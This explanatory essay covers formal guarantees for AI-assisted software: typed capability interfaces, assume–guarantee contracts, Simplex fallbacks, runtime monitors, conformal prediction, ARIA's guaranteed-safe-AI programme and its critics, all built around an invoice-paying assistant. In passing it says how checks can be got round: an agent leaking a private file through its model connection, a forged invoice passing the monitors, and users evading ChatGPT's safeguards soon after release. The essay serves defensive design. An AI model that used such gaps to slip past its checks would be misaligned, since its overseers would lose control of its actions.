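Somebody has to write the typed interface. TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer-service domain needed a few hundred more to describe its tools. Models can draft much of this code, but people have to review it because a mistake can silently remove the protection. If a developer declares a function that sends money without requiring a capability, the compiler treats it as pure, and a program can call it from inside `map`. The library can also contain code marked `@assumeSafe`, which the compiler exempts from safe mode's restrictions. Researchers have machine-checked proofs about the underlying type system, but not yet about safe mode as a whole.

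Most existing tools come with too little information for this. A model that plans ahead has to write code that processes a tool's result before seeing one, but the tool descriptions in both of Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmarks didn't specify what the results look like, so the researchers had to add this for every tool. Programs outside the typed language are a bigger problem. Once a Scala program starts `git` or a shell script, the types don't restrict what that program does, so developers should run such programs in a sandbox. A sandbox can't replace the types, because it would allow an agent both to read a private file and to contact its hosted model, and the agent could then leak the file by sending it to the model.

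Developers also have to decide which permissions each task needs. Narrow permissions lead to refusals that the owner has to deal with, and too many will probably lead the owner to loosen the rules. Meijer argues that a refused plan hardly matters because the model can write another. That is true if a permitted plan would do the job, but not if the task itself breaks the rules, as when a new supplier sends a genuine first invoice.

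The invoice assistant suits these methods well because it needs only a few tools and the rules on money rarely change. A general coding agent is harder to restrict usefully because it may need permission to run almost any program, and types can enforce little when the permission is that broad.

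## Combining proved code with an unproved model

The invoice assistant combines code that its developers can prove correct with a language model that they can't. To work out what the whole assistant guarantees, they can use assume–guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract, which states what the part guarantees and what it assumes about everything around it. Here are contracts for the daily limit, where `step` is the function that makes all the decisions about payments:

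| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `step` | It receives the state it last returned, and the right date | The orders for one day total at most 5,000 euros, and each has a new number | Lean proof |
| Outer layer | Each order has a new number, and the disk keeps what the program saved | It passes on the state unchanged and sends each order once | Review and tests |
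| Bank | Orders arrive in the agreed format | It pays each order once, in the right amount | The bank's terms |
| Language model | Nothing | Nothing | None needed |

If `step`, the outer layer and the bank all meet their guarantees, one day's orders take at most 5,000 euros from the account.

Two of these contracts depend on each other. `step` needs the right state to choose a new order number, and the outer layer needs new numbers to recognise orders it has already sent. Each guarantee relies only on what has happened up to that point, so the argument isn't circular. The assistant starts in a correct state, so by induction both contracts hold after every event. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) defines contracts in this way, so that at every step a component may assume A and must guarantee G.

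Such reasoning can fail for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If a supplier guarantees to ship once the business has paid, and the business guarantees to pay once the supplier has shipped, both can honour their contracts forever while nobody ships or pays.

### Mixing proofs with tests

Contracts also let developers combine different kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simplified automatic emergency brake. Three sensors estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the system uses the median. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee.

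Suppose the true distance is 40 metres, and the radar and laser are accurate to within 1 metre. If they report 39.5 and 40.4 and the camera reports 90, the median is 40.4. Whatever the camera reports, the median always lies between the other two values, so it is accurate to within 1 metre too.

The developers can therefore prove that the estimate is accurate in good conditions, and need to test only narrow vehicles and bad weather. Suppose these make up a fifth of all driving. If a thousand simulated drives produce no failures, the failure rate in the conditions tested is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If all thousand drives are in the unproved conditions, the rate over all driving is below about 0.06%, because the proof covers the rest. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees for the brake and for a drone than they could get by testing each whole system with the same amount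 of computation. These guarantees depend on the manufacturers' specifications and on how well the simulator represents real roads.

When several parts have only a probable guarantee, their failure rates add up. If the model misreads at most 0.1% of invoices and the bank mishandles at most 0.01% of orders, at most 0.11% of payments go wrong in either way. The chance that two parts both fail is the product of their failure rates only if their errors are independent. Two models that each misread one invoice in a thousand would then both misread the same one only once in a million. But a blurred scan could easily cause both to misread an invoice. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often have such correlated faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead of copies.

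### What the owner can rely on

The assistant's full guarantee has two parts:

- If the trusted base holds, the assistant's payments lose the owner at most 5,000 euros a day, whatever the model does.
- If future invoices resemble the test invoices, the model misreads at most about 0.1% of them, with 95% confidence.

The daily limit doesn't cover other losses, such as late fees on invoices the assistant fails to pay. It also resets every day, so a fraud that nobody notices for 30 days could cost 150,000 euros.

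The error rate of 0.1% is an upper bound, at 95% confidence, from a test on 3,000 independent invoices, all of which the model read correctly. If the model misread a share p of all invoices, the chance of no errors in the test would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and smaller for higher error rates. At 200 invoices a day, a 0.1% error rate would mean an average of one error every five days. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 invoices without an error. A single error in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

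Independence is hard to achieve here too. If the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the model's errors depend mainly on the layout, the test provides closer to 30 independent observations than 3,000. With 30 successes, we can only bound the error rate for a new supplier's layout at about 10%.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a similar example. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, we can be about 63% confident that its failure rate is below one per million miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. Even then, the estimate may stop being valid if other people start driving more aggressively around such cars.

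A forged invoice invalidates the estimate in the same way, because the forger chooses the invoice. Suppose one layout in 100,000 makes the model read 900 euros as 4,900. The test will almost certainly miss that layout, but a supplier who discovers it can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

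Invoices can be unfamiliar to the model even when nobody intends harm. For example, a new Swiss supplier might write an amount as 1'200.50. The model's provider might also replace the model. In any of these cases, the error rate could be as high as 100%. The daily limit still holds because its proof covers every reply the model could give, regardless of where the invoices come from.

### A fallback that takes over

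Engineers who build vehicles and aircraft often want to use a controller that is too complex to verify. In the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001), they pair it with a simple, verified controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the design also includes a monitor, which determines whether the complex controller may continue or the simple one must take over.

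The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, then by the next check the car may be 2 metres closer and need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the gap is less than about 43.2 metres. It only has to allow for the worst the learned controller could do in a tenth of a second, so it needs no model of how that controller works.

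The assumption that the fallback can still recover fails most easily. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second each second, and it would need 200 metres to stop. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that a safety case must show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe. The safety case must also examine everything the controllers share, such as sensors, power and memory.

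In Simplex, a fallback with a small proven safe region makes the monitor interrupt the learned controller more than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore prepared several fallbacks and worked out at run time which regions were safe in the current situation. They tested Simplex on a path-following robot, in simulation and on physical hardware. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when it used a controller trained by imitation.

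The assistant's fallback is to ask the owner instead of paying. This is easier than stopping a car, because an unsent payment usually does no harm until the invoice is due. But the assistant has to show the owner the original invoice, because if it shows only the amount the model extracted, the owner may approve a misread amount.

A system can also stay safe but fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters for vehicles check for dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within budget. The assistant could spend the day's allowance on invoices that aren't due for weeks and have nothing left for an urgent one.

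### Monitors that check assumptions

A run-time monitor can also check the assumptions behind a guarantee. The assistant's error rate applies only to familiar invoices, so a monitor could send the owner any invoice with a new layout or an amount more than twice the supplier's usual one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends taking the thresholds for such checks from tests and the safety rules from verified properties.

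This works only if the problem affects something the monitor measures. A fraudulent supplier who copies last month's genuine invoice and changes the date would pass both checks. A similar limit applies to cloud management software. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that examines changes proposed by AI agents before they take effect. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but whether an approved change is the right one is still probabilistic and depends on how well the developers calibrated the system.

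### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that has a known chance of including the right one. The developers could set it up for invoice amounts as follows:

1. Collect 999 invoices whose correct amounts are known.
2. Give each invoice a score for how implausible the model found the correct amount.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the threshold.
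4. For a new invoice, keep every possible amount whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new invoice comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct amount is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set includes the correct amount. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets. For a clear invoice, the set might contain only 900 euros, and the assistant could pay that amount. For a smudged one, the set might contain both 900 and 9,000, and the assistant would ask the owner.

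The 99% is an average over all invoices. If 800 out of 1,000 sets contain a single amount, all ten expected errors could be among those 800, which would make the error rate for automatic payments 1.25%. The method could also be wrong every time for one supplier with unusual invoices.

The assumption most likely to fail is that new invoices come from the same source as the old ones. Conformal prediction relies on this assumption, as the test on 3,000 invoices does, so it offers no protection against forgers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such shifts to be normal because using powerful AI itself creates new situations. It therefore seems best for the assistant to use conformal prediction to decide which invoices the owner should see, and to rely on the proof to limit losses.

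### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want quantitative guarantees for AI systems that could do serious harm. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It may supply a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

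Specifications about outcomes require the world model. "Orders total at most 5,000 euros" concerns only the program's output, but "the business doesn't pay for goods it never receives" also depends on what suppliers do.

A world model can include a set of things a person might do without predicting which of them the person will do. The verifier then has to prove the specification for all of them. For example, the assistant's proof allows suppliers to send any invoice at any time. Its world model consists of little more than the assumptions about the disk, the clock and the bank.

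The model can also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a system for a limited period of operation, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. For autonomous cars, they also want monitors that check the world model's assumptions, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules.

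### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has run a £59 million programme based on these ideas since 2024. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the decision to cancel an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. General models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

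Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It is due to end in late 2027. It is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. These projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Energy grids and supply chains remain among the longer-term aims, but the programme is concentrating on software for now because exact specifications are easiest to write there.

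### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to check that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. The paper cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if verification removed every bug.

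Harm to people is even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. No one could collect the starting data either. A Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

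Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. This test would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies. It still requires a reliable model of how proteins interact, and Ammann concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

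Steve Omohundro, another co-author, makes a stronger reply in the comments on Ammann's post. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the DNA machine would only have to refuse everything else. The machine would then only need to compare text, much as the assistant's approved list avoids the question of which suppliers are honest. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and if it approved a dangerous one by mistake, the machine would make it with a valid proof.

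Dickson also says that advocates expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the specification can allow for a probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but the guarantee then depends on numbers that somebody has to estimate.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used testing tool, objects that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time examining threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then criticise the assumptions more easily, although they may still be false.

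The two sides partly agree. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software, and Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann also doesn't expect it to suit problems that depend on what individual people do. They disagree mainly about the cases in between, such as power grids, where a working demonstration would be better evidence than further argument.

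### Which objections apply to ordinary software

Dickson's argument about physical harm hardly affects the daily limit, which the program can check by adding up the amounts in payment orders, without modeling a supplier's mind or defining harm. The lack of starting data isn't a serious problem either, because the program needs only its own payment log. Both objections do apply to the goal of ensuring that every invoice is genuine, since that depends on deliveries and people's honesty.

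Dickson expected AI to give major help with such guarantees only once it was superintelligent, but it already does so for software proofs, as the work on libsignal and xv6 shows. Dickson's prediction that models and specifications would be harder to automate than proofs still seems right. Claude Opus 4.8 could write acceptable specifications for only 56% of the issues in SWE-Proof.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to every assumption in the assistant's contracts. A proof that assumes the bank will pay each order exactly once moves the problem to the bank. But the assumptions about the disk, the clock and the bank fit on a page, so the owner can read them and compare some of them with the bank statements. A model of the world economy would be too large for anyone to check this way.

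Dickson's last objection fully applies to ordinary software. A person who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. If the assistant runs on the owner's computer, the owner can compare the installed program with the one the proof covers. If it runs on a vendor's server, the owner can't inspect the machine, and the vendor could publish a valid proof and run something else. Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to show which program is running, but the owner would have to trust that hardware too.
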